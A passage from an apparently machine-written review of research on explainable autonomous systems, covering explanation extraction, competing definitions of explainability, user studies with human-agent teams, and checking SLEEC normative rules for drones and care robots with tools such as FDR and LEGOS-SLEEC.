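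Writing such entries by hand would be slow and prone to error, so Schwammberger and Klös set out a process for extracting them from models that engineers have already built to design the system:

1. Search the model of each component for the possible causes of each action, and merge the results into one explanation model.
2. Use information about the environment to refine the model for a particular group of recipients.
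3. Deploy the model, and update it when the system meets something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of obstacle.

The drone's flight controller might have two transitions into its "abort" state, one for a critical battery and one for a bystander underneath. Extraction would turn them into two possible reasons for an abort. An explanation for a maintenance engineer could include the battery's voltage, which the teleoperator doesn't need. The process is still mostly a concept. Schwammberger reports example applications to a driving controller and to digital twins (software replicas of physical systems), and leaves automatic extraction from a wider variety of models to future work.

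The system must also keep a record of what happened. *Towards Self-Explaining Digital Systems* (Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues, 2018) proposes adding a layer that stores chains of causes and effects as events occur. When memory runs short, the layer deletes the older part of a chain, so it can still show which state led to an action but not how the system reached that state.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) goes further and routes all of a robot's information through a "Central Executive". This contains a program that uses logical reasoning to choose among prewritten plans, and an Explainer that stores the inputs and the reasons for each choice. In the paper's example, a rover inspects drums of nuclear waste. If it skips a waypoint, it can report that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way. An inspector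 can also ask why the rover can't go to a certain point. The Explainer then gives the planner the instruction to go there as a dry run and reports what blocked it, such as a rule about keeping a distance from the drums.

Luckcuck and colleagues had not implemented the design. It limits neural networks to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images, so that the main decisions stay open to inspection. An explanation that begins "my sensors tell me there is an obstacle" can still be based on an image classifier's mistake, and the design does not explain the classification. The researchers suggest showing the image to the operator, who can then check the classification.

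### Computing an explanation before the deadline

Another approach computes the content of an explanation when the system does something unexpected. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) uses two models of the same machine, one with its actual states and a simpler one with the states that the recipient of the explanation expects. In the paper's examples, the recipient is another system. For instance, a wind park's controller orders a turbine to operate normally and detects that the turbine is adjusting its blades instead.

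The algorithm combines the order, both models and all the turbine's assumptions about itself and the weather into one logical formula. If the formula has no solution, the expected and actual behaviour can't match. A solver then returns a set of statements that contradict each other. The algorithm removes the turbine's assumptions from that set one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest weight, until the formula has a solution. The removed assumptions are the explanation, which in this case is that the wind speed is over the limit.

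In a second example, a traffic controller orders a vehicle to proceed, but the vehicle brakes. The contradiction involves the order, the expectation that the vehicle obeys, the fact that it has detected a pedestrian, and the rule that vehicles stop for pedestrians. Removing either the fact or the rule would resolve it. The algorithm returned the fact, which is more useful if the controller already knows the rule. Someone who didn't know the rule might need it instead, so choosing the weights partly involves judging what the recipient knows.

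The calculation took 0.2 seconds for a turbine model with 10 states, 2.4 seconds with 17, 33 seconds with 24 and 72 seconds with 31. On these figures, a drone whose model had 24 states would miss its three-second deadline by half a minute. Adding machines increased the time much less, and ten vehicles took only 0.6 seconds. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider it infeasible to solve such problems during operation, and plan to store explanations in advance for situations that engineers can foresee.

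### Correct explanations and good ones

Schwammberger calls an explanation correct if it follows logically from models of the system and its environment that engineers have proved correct. Schwammberger calls it good if it is derived from a correct explanation and measurably helps a particular group of recipients understand what is being explained, so a false explanation is not good even if it satisfies the operator.

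Correctness is the quality of an explanation that engineers can prove. If the drone's internal explanation is because(abort, battery critical), a tool can check that it follows from the models and the recorded events. The proof applies only to this internal expression, so its translation into the sentence on the operator's screen must preserve the meaning. The models must also be accurate, because an explanation proved from a wrong model can be false.

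Assessing whether an explanation is good requires studies with users, because the definition of goodness includes a measurable effect on people. The same explanation can be good for a maintenance engineer and bad for a teleoperator. Schwammberger cites a literature review that found little empirical evidence on goodness, and researchers who do measure understanding define explainability in several competing ways.

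### Choosing the moment

The deadline for a message is not always the best time to deliver it. A drone's operator may be landing another aircraft when the abort happens. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail at a critical moment can delay an operator's decisions, and suggest shorter explanations in emergencies. The recipient also matters. In *Explain It for Safety*, Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues argue that explanations can reduce the risk in traffic conflicts if they reach the right road user.

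Bairy and colleagues choose the moment of an explanation from a model of the recipient's attention. A designer could express a simple form of this idea in FRETISH by adding the operator's state to the trigger:

Upon aborted & operator_free Drone shall within 3 seconds satisfy cause_told

If the operator is busy when the mission aborts, the condition becomes true and the three seconds start only when they are free. But if the attention model never registers the operator as free, the drone never has to explain the abort. A separate rule requiring an explanation within a longer limit, such as 30 seconds, whatever the operator is doing, would close this gap. The drone also has to estimate operator_free from indirect signs such as eye movements or recent commands. A proof that the drone meets the requirement relies on that estimate, so it can't show that the operator was paying attention.

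### A hospital robot

Bersani and colleagues carried the engineering approach through to a working prototype, which they tried on a simulated hospital mission. A robot leads a patient to a waiting room, follows a doctor to fetch equipment and carry it to an examination room, and then brings the patient there. One requirement is that the doctor can understand what affects the patient's fatigue. Another is that the system administrator can understand what affects the chance of completing the mission in time, which the researchers write as

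◇[0,τ] (all services complete)

where τ is the time limit.

The formal part runs before the mission. The researchers modelled the people, the robot and its battery with automata that include chance and continuous quantities such as fatigue. They drew 1,000 random combinations of factors, including walking speeds, the patient's age group and health, and the robot's settings. For each combination, they used statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities and averages from many simulated runs. They then trained machine-learning models to predict the results for new combinations.

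During the mission, sensors supply the factors' current values, and standard techniques for interpreting machine learning show which factors influence the prediction. The doctor gets a ranking of factors for the current situation, and the administrator gets plots of how each setting affects success on average.

Accuracy levelled off at about 600 training examples, which took roughly six and a half days of model checking to produce. Training took less than three seconds. The best fatigue model had a mean squared error of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its typical error was around 10 percentage points. The best success model scored a mission that would succeed higher than one that would fail about 96% of the time.

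In one case the system predicted 79% fatigue. The patient's old age contributed most, but the doctor's walking speed and starting position, which the doctor could change, also raised the figure. Changing these two factors lowered the prediction to 43%, a drop much larger than the typical error. The administrator's plots suggested settings for the robot's fatigue thresholds that maximised the chance of success, although that chance varied only from about 26% to 33% across the plotted range.

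This design avoids the delay that Alkhiyami and colleagues ran into, because the slow analysis finishes before anyone asks a question. But it weakens the link between the explanation and the formal model. The ranking describes a simple approximation of a machine-learning model, which itself approximates the simulations, so nobody has proved the ranking correct in Schwammberger's sense. It is also unclear how good the explanations are, since only Bersani and colleagues have judged them so far. They plan to test the explanations with real stakeholders.

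### Punctual but uninformative messages

A drone could meet its three-second deadline every time by sending the message "Mission aborted for operational reasons". FRET treats cause_told as either true or false, and the engineers decide what makes it true. If they count any message as enough, the drone meets the requirement. The message could even be correct in Schwammberger's sense, since the drone's model implies that some condition for aborting held.

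Chakraborty and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. One English requirement was for the dressing robot to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was for it to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which covers what happens after the robot detects speech but no longer requires it to listen.

The remedy is to specify the content cause by cause. Suppose the flight controller sets by_battery or by_bystander when it decides to abort, and keeps that flag until the next take-off. For the battery, the requirements are:

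- Upon by_battery Drone shall within 3 seconds satisfy battery_message
- Drone shall always satisfy battery_message → by_battery

The bystander case needs a matching pair of rules. Without the "always" rules, a drone could send both messages after every abort and still pass. Another rule must require every abort to set exactly one flag. Otherwise, the drone could send no message after an abort with an unlisted cause, such as a lost satellite signal. The flags must record the controller's actual decision, since the battery may become critical while the drone is already flying home because of a bystander. With these rules, an operator who knows them and sees a message also knows the cause, as the knowledge-based view requires.

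Someone still has to decide which causes to list and how much detail each message needs. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) describes a trial of interviews, brainstorming and task analysis at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck. Participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. Their requirements were vague or contradictory, and brainstorming sessions drifted towards more familiar system properties.

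## Explainability as understanding measured in people

Researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to do and how well, are familiar with the lack of a shared idea of explainability found at Daimler Truck. Many of them treat explainability as a quality of the system, like usability, and define it by its effect on people. On their view, a drone is explainable only if particular people understand something about it from the information they receive, so nobody can establish this by examining the drone alone.

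Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, give the example of a navigation system that sends a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because of a reported accident. An engineer could find the reason in the system's log of traffic messages, but the average driver could not, so they conclude that the log is not an explanation for drivers. A symbol on the map at the accident site might be one. They judge an explanation by its effect on a "representative agent", who has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so one driver who cannot read maps does not disqualify the symbol. They also hold that merely feeling one has understood is not enough.

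### Five definitions

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) defines explainability in terms that later definitions build on. A piece of information explains X if processing it in context C makes any representative of target group G understand X with respect to aspect Y. A system is explainable if some means can produce such information. In Bohlender and Köhl's version, the means can be the system itself, another program or a human expert.

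Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. They define a system as explainable if an explainer, by giving information, enables an addressee to understand an aspect of the system in a context. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, require the information to make that aspect "interpretable" by a target group. Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff (2024), in *Explainability Engineering Challenges*, add the goal of the explanation. For instance, when a car is about to swerve into the oncoming lane, the goal of explaining this to its passengers could be to get them to trust the decision.

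*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares these four definitions and combines them. Under the combined definition, an explanation only has to contribute to a representative's understanding, because one message is rarely enough for full understanding. The paper also separates the system that explains from the system being explained, and gives each its own context. In its example, a coffee machine fails to fill an order because it is cleaning itself, and a phone app later tells the customer why.

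| Definition | Required effect | Recipient | Aspect separate from X | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | Makes them understand | Any representative of a group | Yes | No |
| Chazette and colleagues | Enables them to understand | An addressee | No | No |
| Bersani and colleagues | Makes X interpretable | A group | No | No |
| Schwammberger and colleagues | Makes X understandable | A group | No | Yes |
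| Leue and colleagues | Contributes to understanding | Any representative of a group | No | Yes |

All five definitions of an explainable system include a context.

Leue and colleagues then tighten their definition with Schwammberger's two conditions for a good explanation, that it is provably correct and that it measurably contributes to understanding. They concede that something can be an explanation without meeting these conditions, but they consider explanations based on false information undesirable. Taken literally, the tighter definition excludes a true message that every operator understands if nobody can prove it correct. Such exclusions could be common, since Leue and colleagues doubt that a model of a system's surroundings can be completely correct.

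### One message under each definition

Suppose the drone's screen correctly reads "Abort: cell 3 at 3.1 V", meaning that one battery cell is too weak for the flight to continue. Most teleoperators gather that something electrical is wrong, but not that the drone needs a fresh battery. One teleoperator, who used to repair drones, understands at once.

Under Chazette and colleagues' definition, the drone is explainable relative to the former repairer. Under Köhl and colleagues' definition, the message is not an explanation for teleoperators as a group, because a typical teleoperator does not come to understand the abort from it. It could still be an explanation for maintenance engineers. Under the definition with a goal, the message is an explanation for teleoperators if they need it only to tell a technical fault from a bystander under the drone, but not if they need it to know to change the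 battery.

The message also meets the looser definition of Leue and colleagues, because ruling out a bystander contributes to understanding the abort. To meet the tighter one, it would need a proof of correctness and a measured effect. Whether it is "interpretable", the word Bersani and colleagues use, is undecided until someone sets a score to measure that. The answer can also depend on context, since an operator who understands the message in a debriefing might not understand it while landing another aircraft.

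If a contract requires only that "the drone shall be explainable", the engineers and the customer can disagree about whether the finished drone complies.

### Turning understanding into a test

Bersani and colleagues write the requirement as an inequality:

Q_E(M) ≥ ε

Q_E(M) is the quality of the explanations the means M produces, and ε is the minimum quality the recipients set. In the paper's example, a nurse and a hospital robot compete for the same medical kit. The nurse rates a sample of explanations of the outcome on a scale of 1 to 5, and the system passes if the average rating exceeds a threshold such as 4.

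Ratings are cheap to collect, but they measure opinion. A drone that blamed every abort on the battery in a clear, polite sentence could score above 4. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite experiments in which people consistently overestimated how well they could explain everyday objects. They propose testing what people can do instead, and group the relevant abilities into six clusters:

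- recognising what a piece of information means
- assessing whether the system's behaviour is adequate
- predicting what the system will do
- intervening to get a desired result
- explaining how or why something happened
- designing such a system

The later abilities tend to be harder, but a system needs to support only those its recipients need. A teleoperator deciding what to do after an abort needs to be able to intervene, and an accident investigator needs to be able to explain. Researchers have tested most of these abilities, for example by asking people to predict a program's output for new inputs or to find the input that would change it. Bohlender and Köhl warn that success at a task can be misleading, because an engineer given a ready-made fix can repair a bug without understanding it. A test for the drone should therefore require a step that the message does not state.

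The target group should also be chosen carefully. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison of human-robot teams with autonomous robots in search and rescue used only expert operators, and argues for including people with different levels of experience.

An acceptance criterion for the drone could read:

> At least 80% of certified teleoperators with less than a year's experience choose the right next step within 20 seconds of each of four simulated aborts while also landing a second aircraft.

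The simulator randomly assigns each abort one of three equally likely causes: a critically low battery, a bystander or a lost satellite signal. Each cause calls for a different next step. A participant who guesses has a 1 in 81 chance of getting all four aborts right.

Sixty teleoperators take the test, and the drone passes if at least 54 succeed. These numbers come from the binomial distribution. If only 80% of the whole group could do the task, 54 or more of the 60 would succeed about 3% of the time, so a drone at or below that threshold is unlikely to pass by luck. If 95% could do the task, the drone would pass about 97% of the time, but if 90% could, it would pass only 61% of the time. With 20 participants, all 20 would have to succeed to keep the risk of a lucky pass below 5%, and a drone would then fail about 64% of the time even if 95% of the group could do the task.

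This criterion measures whether operators understand the abort, regardless of how they came to understand it. To show that the message contributes, as Leue and colleagues require, the engineers would need a second group that sees only "Mission aborted". Some people in that group might work out the cause from the length of the flight, so the message's effect is only the difference in understanding between the two groups.

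Statistics cannot determine the 80% and the 20 seconds, which are matters of judgement. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) describes explainability as hard to elicit, negotiate and validate. *Automatic generation of explainability requirements and software explanations from user reviews* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) reports that turning the needs users express into structured requirements remains difficult.

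### Experiments with human-agent teams

Experiments show why the choice of measure matters. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested whether explanations help people learn what their software teammates can do. Participants worked with two agents in two simulated exercises, damage repair aboard a ship and urban search and rescue. Team members could ask each other to take over tasks. Each participant did one exercise with agents that gave reasons for their requests and refusals, and the other with agents that did not. The analysis covered 36 of the 44 people recruited, because technical problems affected the other eight.

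After working with the explaining agents, participants were better at predicting when an agent would request, accept or refuse a task. They averaged 0.74 out of 1, against 0.59 without explanations (p = 0.030), a difference of a little more than half a standard deviation. They also gave more valid reasons for the agents' behaviour, 7.67 on average against 4.67. But explanations did not significantly change two other scores, which measured whether participants knew the best agent for a task and the best task for an agent. With three scores, a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.017, so the evidence for better prediction is weaker than the p-value of 0.030 suggests.

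Participants were about equally confident in their predictions with and without explanations, but their predictions were more accurate with explanations. A questionnaire about confidence would have missed this improvement in accuracy, which was the main benefit.

Schadd and colleagues conclude that explanations did not improve the team's performance. They base this on ratings of how smoothly the collaboration went, not on the time taken or the number of victims rescued, so the study leaves open whether the teams did better work. The evidence on mental effort is also unclear, because they describe the effect of explanations as non-significant but list p = 0.012 in the results table. In a pilot with only software agents, teams whose members knew each other's skills and exchanged tasks accordingly finished the easier ship exercise in little more than half the time of teams that never exchanged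 tasks. This suggests that there was room to improve.

Kap's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (2022), did measure results. In it, 46 people led a simulated search and rescue mission with robots that gave and requested advice. The robots gave one group explanations in the style that an earlier survey had ranked best for a team leader in each situation, and gave the other group explanations in randomly chosen styles.

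| Measure | Adapted style | Random style | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding of the robot (1–7) | 5.99 | 5.33 | d = 0.87 | 0.006 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.32 | 4.84 | d = 0.74 | 0.016 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1–7) | 5.87 | 5.07 | r = 0.30 | 0.046 |
| Situation awareness score | 83.9 | 82.1 | d = 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Survivors saved | 36.2% | 34.4% | r = 0.12 | 0.43 |
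| Times the leader followed the robot's advice | 4.70 | 6.17 | r = 0.31 | 0.038 |

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, and r is an effect size for rank-based tests. The situation awareness score came from questions about the mission that participants answered during a pause halfway through.

The adapted style clearly changed how people felt about the robot. It is uncertain whether it also changed what they knew or achieved, because the study was too small to detect effects of the size it observed. Detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations with 80% probability would take roughly 650 participants. The last row of the table is also hard to interpret, because leaders who trusted the robot more followed its advice less often, and this is an improvement only if the advice they rejected was bad.

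### Over-reliance and workload

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a method that could answer this question. It compares two ways of explaining the output of a drone intrusion detection system, and records each participant's decision before and after they use the explanation interface. One score measures how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice from the AI. The other measures how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. If the second score falls, people may be giving up correct judgements because of the explanations.

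*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises research in which explanations alone were often insufficient and sometimes increased over-reliance, especially when they were demanding to read or merely made the system seem more plausible. People can also rely on a system too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, participants missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled on 1.7%. More trust in the AI would have reduced the missed opportunities but caused participants to be misled more often.

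The military review also reports that more automation often reduces an operator's workload and improves routine performance, but operators become less aware of the situation and recover less well when the automation fails. An explanation given during a failure therefore has to make sense to an operator who may not have been following events.

Two recent driving-simulator experiments examined this kind of moment, when a person has to take over from an automated car. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) relates drivers' situation awareness and spare mental capacity to their reaction times and to subjective and objective measures of how well they took over. *When Context Dominates* (2026) combines two hazards, an unexpected pedestrian and a crash, with different secondary tasks, including an auditory memory test. Neither experiment tests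 explanations, but a drone study could use the same methods. It could compare explained and unexplained aborts under light and heavy workload, and measure both what operators understand and how well they take control.

### Whether a proof can replace a test

Those who define explainability by its effect on people argue that information can be available without being understood. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives the example of an object falling from a table. Everyone can see it fall, but how well they understand the fall depends on how much physics they know. The TNO experiment offers some support, because participants could watch the agents at work throughout but still predicted their behaviour less well without explanations. However, nobody checked whether watching gave participants enough information to work out the agents' reasons.

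Defenders of the formal approach can reply that availability is necessary, since even a trained operator can't tell apart two runs that look the same. A model checker can also examine every run of the model, including one where the battery becomes critical just as a bystander walks underneath. A test with four aborts per person may never include that case. The formal result also doesn't depend on who took part, whereas experienced teleoperators might pass a test that new ones would fail.

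The argument from necessity is sound for knowing a cause with certainty, provided that the model includes everything the operator can observe. A model of the screen alone would omit, for example, what a security guard tells the operator by radio about a bystander. Operators can also give the right answer without knowing the cause. If nine aborts in ten are due to the battery, someone who always answers "battery" has about a two in three chance of being right on all four of four randomly chosen aborts. This is a reason to make the causes equally common in the test. The looser definition of Leue and colleagues also doesn't require full information, since a message that only rules out a bystander contributes to understanding.

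The other two advantages are real, but the formal result is the same for every group of operators only because it assumes an ideal reader.

Part of the disagreement is over what "explainability" means. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) defines it as the potential of information to be used for explaining, and treats explaining as a separate act. Under that definition, a proof about the available information can establish explainability, and user studies measure how well someone has used that information to explain.

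A fire brigade still needs to test whether its operators understand the drone, even if the definition of explainability changes. Running the formal check first avoids testing 60 people on a screen that cannot show them the cause.

### Evidence that would link the two

A proof could replace some user tests if researchers showed that the property it establishes predicts comprehension. They could build a dozen displays for the same drone, six that pass the formal check and six that fail it, matched for length and reading difficulty. Operators who had not seen the displays would then take the test described above under light and heavy workloads.

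Low scores on the displays that fail the check would mainly confirm that the model lists the operator's observations correctly, since the operator cannot distinguish the causes from those displays. Scores on the displays that pass would matter more. If nearly all of these displays met the 80% threshold, and the result held for other groups of operators and other machines, engineers would have grounds to rely on the proof for similar displays. If their scores ranged from near guessing to near perfect, the check would be too coarse to predict understanding.

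In that case, researchers could try a stricter property that limits how many past observations an operator must remember or how many reasoning steps they need. Leue and colleagues already list a model of the recipient among their requirements. Such a model would let a tool check an explanation using more realistic assumptions about the reader. But researchers would have to set the model's limits from experiments with people, and test its predictions on different operators.

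## Rules written down and checked before deployment

A drone can explain every aborted mission clearly and still film bystanders without warning them. Many researchers want engineers to rule out such behaviour before release. They turn laws, ethical principles and customs into explicit rules, check that the rules don't conflict, and verify that the system's design follows them.

Much of this work concerns SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes them as rules about how a system responds to the conditions it meets, not about its overall goals.

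### Five stages

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides norm operationalisation into five stages. Its running example is a care robot that helps someone with mild impairments to cook and calls for help after a fall or in a fire.

1. Engineers list what the robot can sense and do. Some abilities raise new concerns, as a camera does for privacy. Others are necessary to meet a norm. A robot that can detect a fall, for example, also needs a way to call for help.
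2. Ethicists, lawyers, users and others choose the principles that apply, find a concrete stand-in for each, and write rules about it. For respect for autonomy, the stand-in is the person's assent, which the robot can detect by voice recognition.
3. Software searches the rules for conflicts and other defects.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot's training data and into guardrails that block forbidden actions while it runs.
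5. Software checks a model of the design against the rules.

A failure at any stage stops deployment, although the team can first go back and revise its earlier work. Calinescu and colleagues regard a cancelled project as a good outcome if the alternative is a robot that violates norms. A project might end because stakeholders cannot agree, a necessary sensor is too expensive, or the robot is no longer useful without a capability the team had to remove.

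In the proposal's example, each failed check leads to a new rule or a new design, and the project continues. A developer could therefore pass a check by weakening the rule, and the proposal does not specify who decides when a revision has gone too far.

### The rule language

Getir Yaman and colleagues worked with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists to develop a language for these rules. Its basic elements are events and measures. An event, such as CameraStart or SoundAlarm, happens at a moment. A measure is a value that the system can look up at any time, such as the temperature, whether a person is nearby, or whether the wind is light, moderate or strong.

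In this language, the drone's warning rule, Rule2, is "when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds". If the loudspeaker might fail, the experts can add "otherwise GoHome", which requires the drone to fly home if two seconds pass without an alarm.

Rule3, "when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes", keeps a drone with a blaring alarm away from the operators at its base. After "not", the word "within" sets how long a ban lasts, so the drone must not go home for 5 minutes after sounding its alarm. Every ban must have a time limit so that no rule can disable a capability permanently.

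The word "unless" introduces a defeater, a circumstance in which the rule lapses or requires something else. Rule4 has two of them: "when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35". It reflects a different view from Rule2, because it treats a loud alarm beside a person as antisocial. There are four cases:

| Person nearby | Temperature | What Rule4 requires |
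|---|---|---|
| No | 35 °C or less | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | 35 °C or less | Fly home |
| No | Above 35 °C | Nothing |
| Yes | Above 35 °C | Nothing |

The last defeater whose condition holds decides the outcome. The drone may film freely when the temperature is above 35 °C, because such heat suggests a fire, which outweighs the bystander's privacy.

### Two readings of "unless"

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the rules into classical logic instead. They read "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, meaning that φ holds if ψ does not. This does not specify what happens if ψ does hold. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" allows for Ana joining remotely from Rome. Adding "in which case χ" covers that case with a second condition, ψ → χ.

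Their example is a care robot that someone asks to open the curtains. The robot should do so, unless the person is undressed, in which case it refuses and says why, unless the person is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Let a mean that the person asks, d that they are dressed and h that they are highly distressed. Let o, n and s be the obligations to open the curtains, not to open them, and to say why. The rule becomes

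(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

A standard solver can work out what the robot ought to do from this formula and the current facts. If the person asks while undressed and is not highly distressed, the solver derives n and s. Troquard and colleagues also implemented the rule in Prolog and in answer set programming, two forms of logic programming that robot platforms already support.

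The translated rule is at most quadratically longer than the original. Deciding whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if every condition is a single negated fact and every response is a single positive fact. The translation has no deadlines, so it specifies what the robot must do but not by when.

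The two approaches also treat nested defeaters differently. In Troquard and colleagues' translation, a later exception matters only if the earlier one applies. Under Rule4, if nobody is nearby and the temperature is 40 °C, the first exception does not apply, so the drone must sound its alarm. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' version, the drone doesn't have to do anything. The curtain example doesn't show the difference, because a distressed person who is dressed gets the curtains opened either way. Troquard and colleagues note in passing that the clauses could be grouped differently. The English wording fits both readings, so experts who write such rules would be wise to ask for a table of cases like the one above.

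*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026), a more recent proposal, instead uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. That could suit a condition such as "highly distressed".

### Rules as processes with a clock

Getir Yaman and colleagues define the meaning of their rules in tock-CSP. This is a process algebra, a notation that describes a system by the events it can take part in and their order. A special event called tock marks the passing of one unit of time, which is one second for the drone. Rule2 becomes a process with these steps:

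1. Wait for CameraStart.
2. Read personNearby before the next tock.
3. If nobody is nearby, return to step 1. If someone is, allow at most two tocks before SoundAlarm.
4. After SoundAlarm, return to step 1.

To find conflicts, the software runs the processes for two rules in parallel, so that any event they share must happen in both at once. The rules conflict if some sequence of events leads to a point where nothing more can happen except, possibly, further tocks, the events that mark the passage of time. The model checker FDR searches for such sequences.

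For instance, one rule requires the drone to fly home within a minute if its battery becomes critical and the temperature is below 25 °C. FDR found that this conflicts with Rule3. In its counterexample, the battery becomes critical at 20 °C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds the minute is up, so the drone must fly home at once, but Rule3 still forbids it.

The processes also block more events than the English wording of the rules suggests. While a process waits for its rule's response, it refuses the other events that the rule mentions. In another pair of rules, when the battery is critical and a person is nearby at 33 °C, one rule requires the drone to fly home and the other requires it to sound its alarm. A drone could do both, but FDR reports a conflict because each process blocks the response that the other is waiting for.

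### A fall and a smoke alarm

Two of the care robot's rules show how a conflict depends on timing:

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | The smoke detector sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

Suppose someone falls at minute 0 and doesn't want the robot to call anyone. R3 then forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke detector sounds at minute s, R2 requires a call between minutes s and s + 2. That whole period lies inside the ban if s + 2 < 4, so the robot has no permitted moment to call if the smoke detector sounds less than two minutes after the fall. With smoke at minute 1, for example, the call is due by minute 3 but forbidden until minute 4. With smoke at minute 3, the robot can still call between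 minutes 4 and 5. (Calinescu and colleagues' explanation gives the ban as three minutes, but the rule itself has four.)

They propose shortening the ban to one minute. The call is never due before minute 2, so the robot would always have at least a minute in which it may call.

This works if the fall comes first, but it can fail if the smoke detector sounds first. Suppose the detector sounds at minute 0 and the robot has not yet called when the person falls at minute 1.5 and refuses help. The call is due by minute 2, but the shorter ban lasts until minute 2.5. The two rules still conflict under Getir Yaman and colleagues' definition, and any ban, however short, allows a similar conflict.

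A robot that calls as soon as it detects smoke avoids the problem, but neither rule requires it to call that quickly. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority over the ban in their description of the guardrails, but not in their revised rules. Adding "unless smokeAlarmActive" as the last defeater of R3 would supply that priority. Together with the one-minute ban, this would cover both orders of events, provided that smokeAlarmActive stays true until the robot has called.

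### Defects of a whole rule set

R3 has another flaw that involves no other rule. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 forbids the robot to call for four minutes and never requires it to call after that. Calinescu and colleagues' revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response, so the team must return to the first stage.

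To find flaws of this kind, a tool has to compare the rules with what people want from the robot. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built such a tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, which analyses all the rules together. Stakeholders can give it purposes, which are behaviours the robot must be able to carry out, and concerns, which are behaviours the rules should prevent. If L(R) is the set of traces that obey every rule in R, the possible defects are:

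- A rule r is redundant if removing it permits nothing new: L(R without r) ⊆ L(R).
- A rule has a vacuous conflict if no trace in L(R) triggers it, so that triggering it always leads to a violation.
- A rule has a situational conflict if some history that has not yet broken any rule triggers it and has no continuation in L(R).
- The rules are insufficient against a concern c if they permit it: L(R) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅.
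- The rules are over-restrictive for a purpose p if they rule it out: L(R) ∩ L(p) = ∅.

In one example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a person's fall and leave the person within 15 minutes of that call. The robot must therefore leave no later than 25 minutes after the fall. If its purpose includes staying for at least 30 minutes, the rules are over-restrictive, even though they don't conflict with each other.

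Redundancy can also involve more than two rules. Suppose one rule says that a request to open the curtains must immediately produce a signal, and another says that the curtains must be open within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule that requires the curtains to be open within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant. Neither of the first two rules implies the third on its own, so checking the rules in pairs would miss the redundancy.

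LEGOS-SLEEC turns each question into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any trace satisfies it. To test whether a rule is redundant, it looks for a trace that breaks that rule and obeys all the others. If there is none, the rule is redundant, and the tool uses the solver's proof to highlight the clauses responsible. Situational conflicts are harder to detect, because the solver must find a history for which every continuation fails. The tool detects only those in which the ban on an event covers the whole period when the event is due.

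The York researchers' own toolkit, SLEEC-TK, works through the rules in pairs:

| | SLEEC-TK with FDR | LEGOS-SLEEC |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Two rules at a time | The whole set |
| Detects | Conflicts and redundancies | These, insufficiency and over-restrictiveness |
| A response without a deadline | May come at any later time | Must come at the same moment as the trigger |
| Can check a design | Yes | No |

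The third row matters when moving a rule set from one tool to the other. In SLEEC-TK, "When MeetingUser then ExamineState" sets no deadline for a medical robot to examine the user's state, but in LEGOS-SLEEC the robot must do so at the same moment it meets the user.

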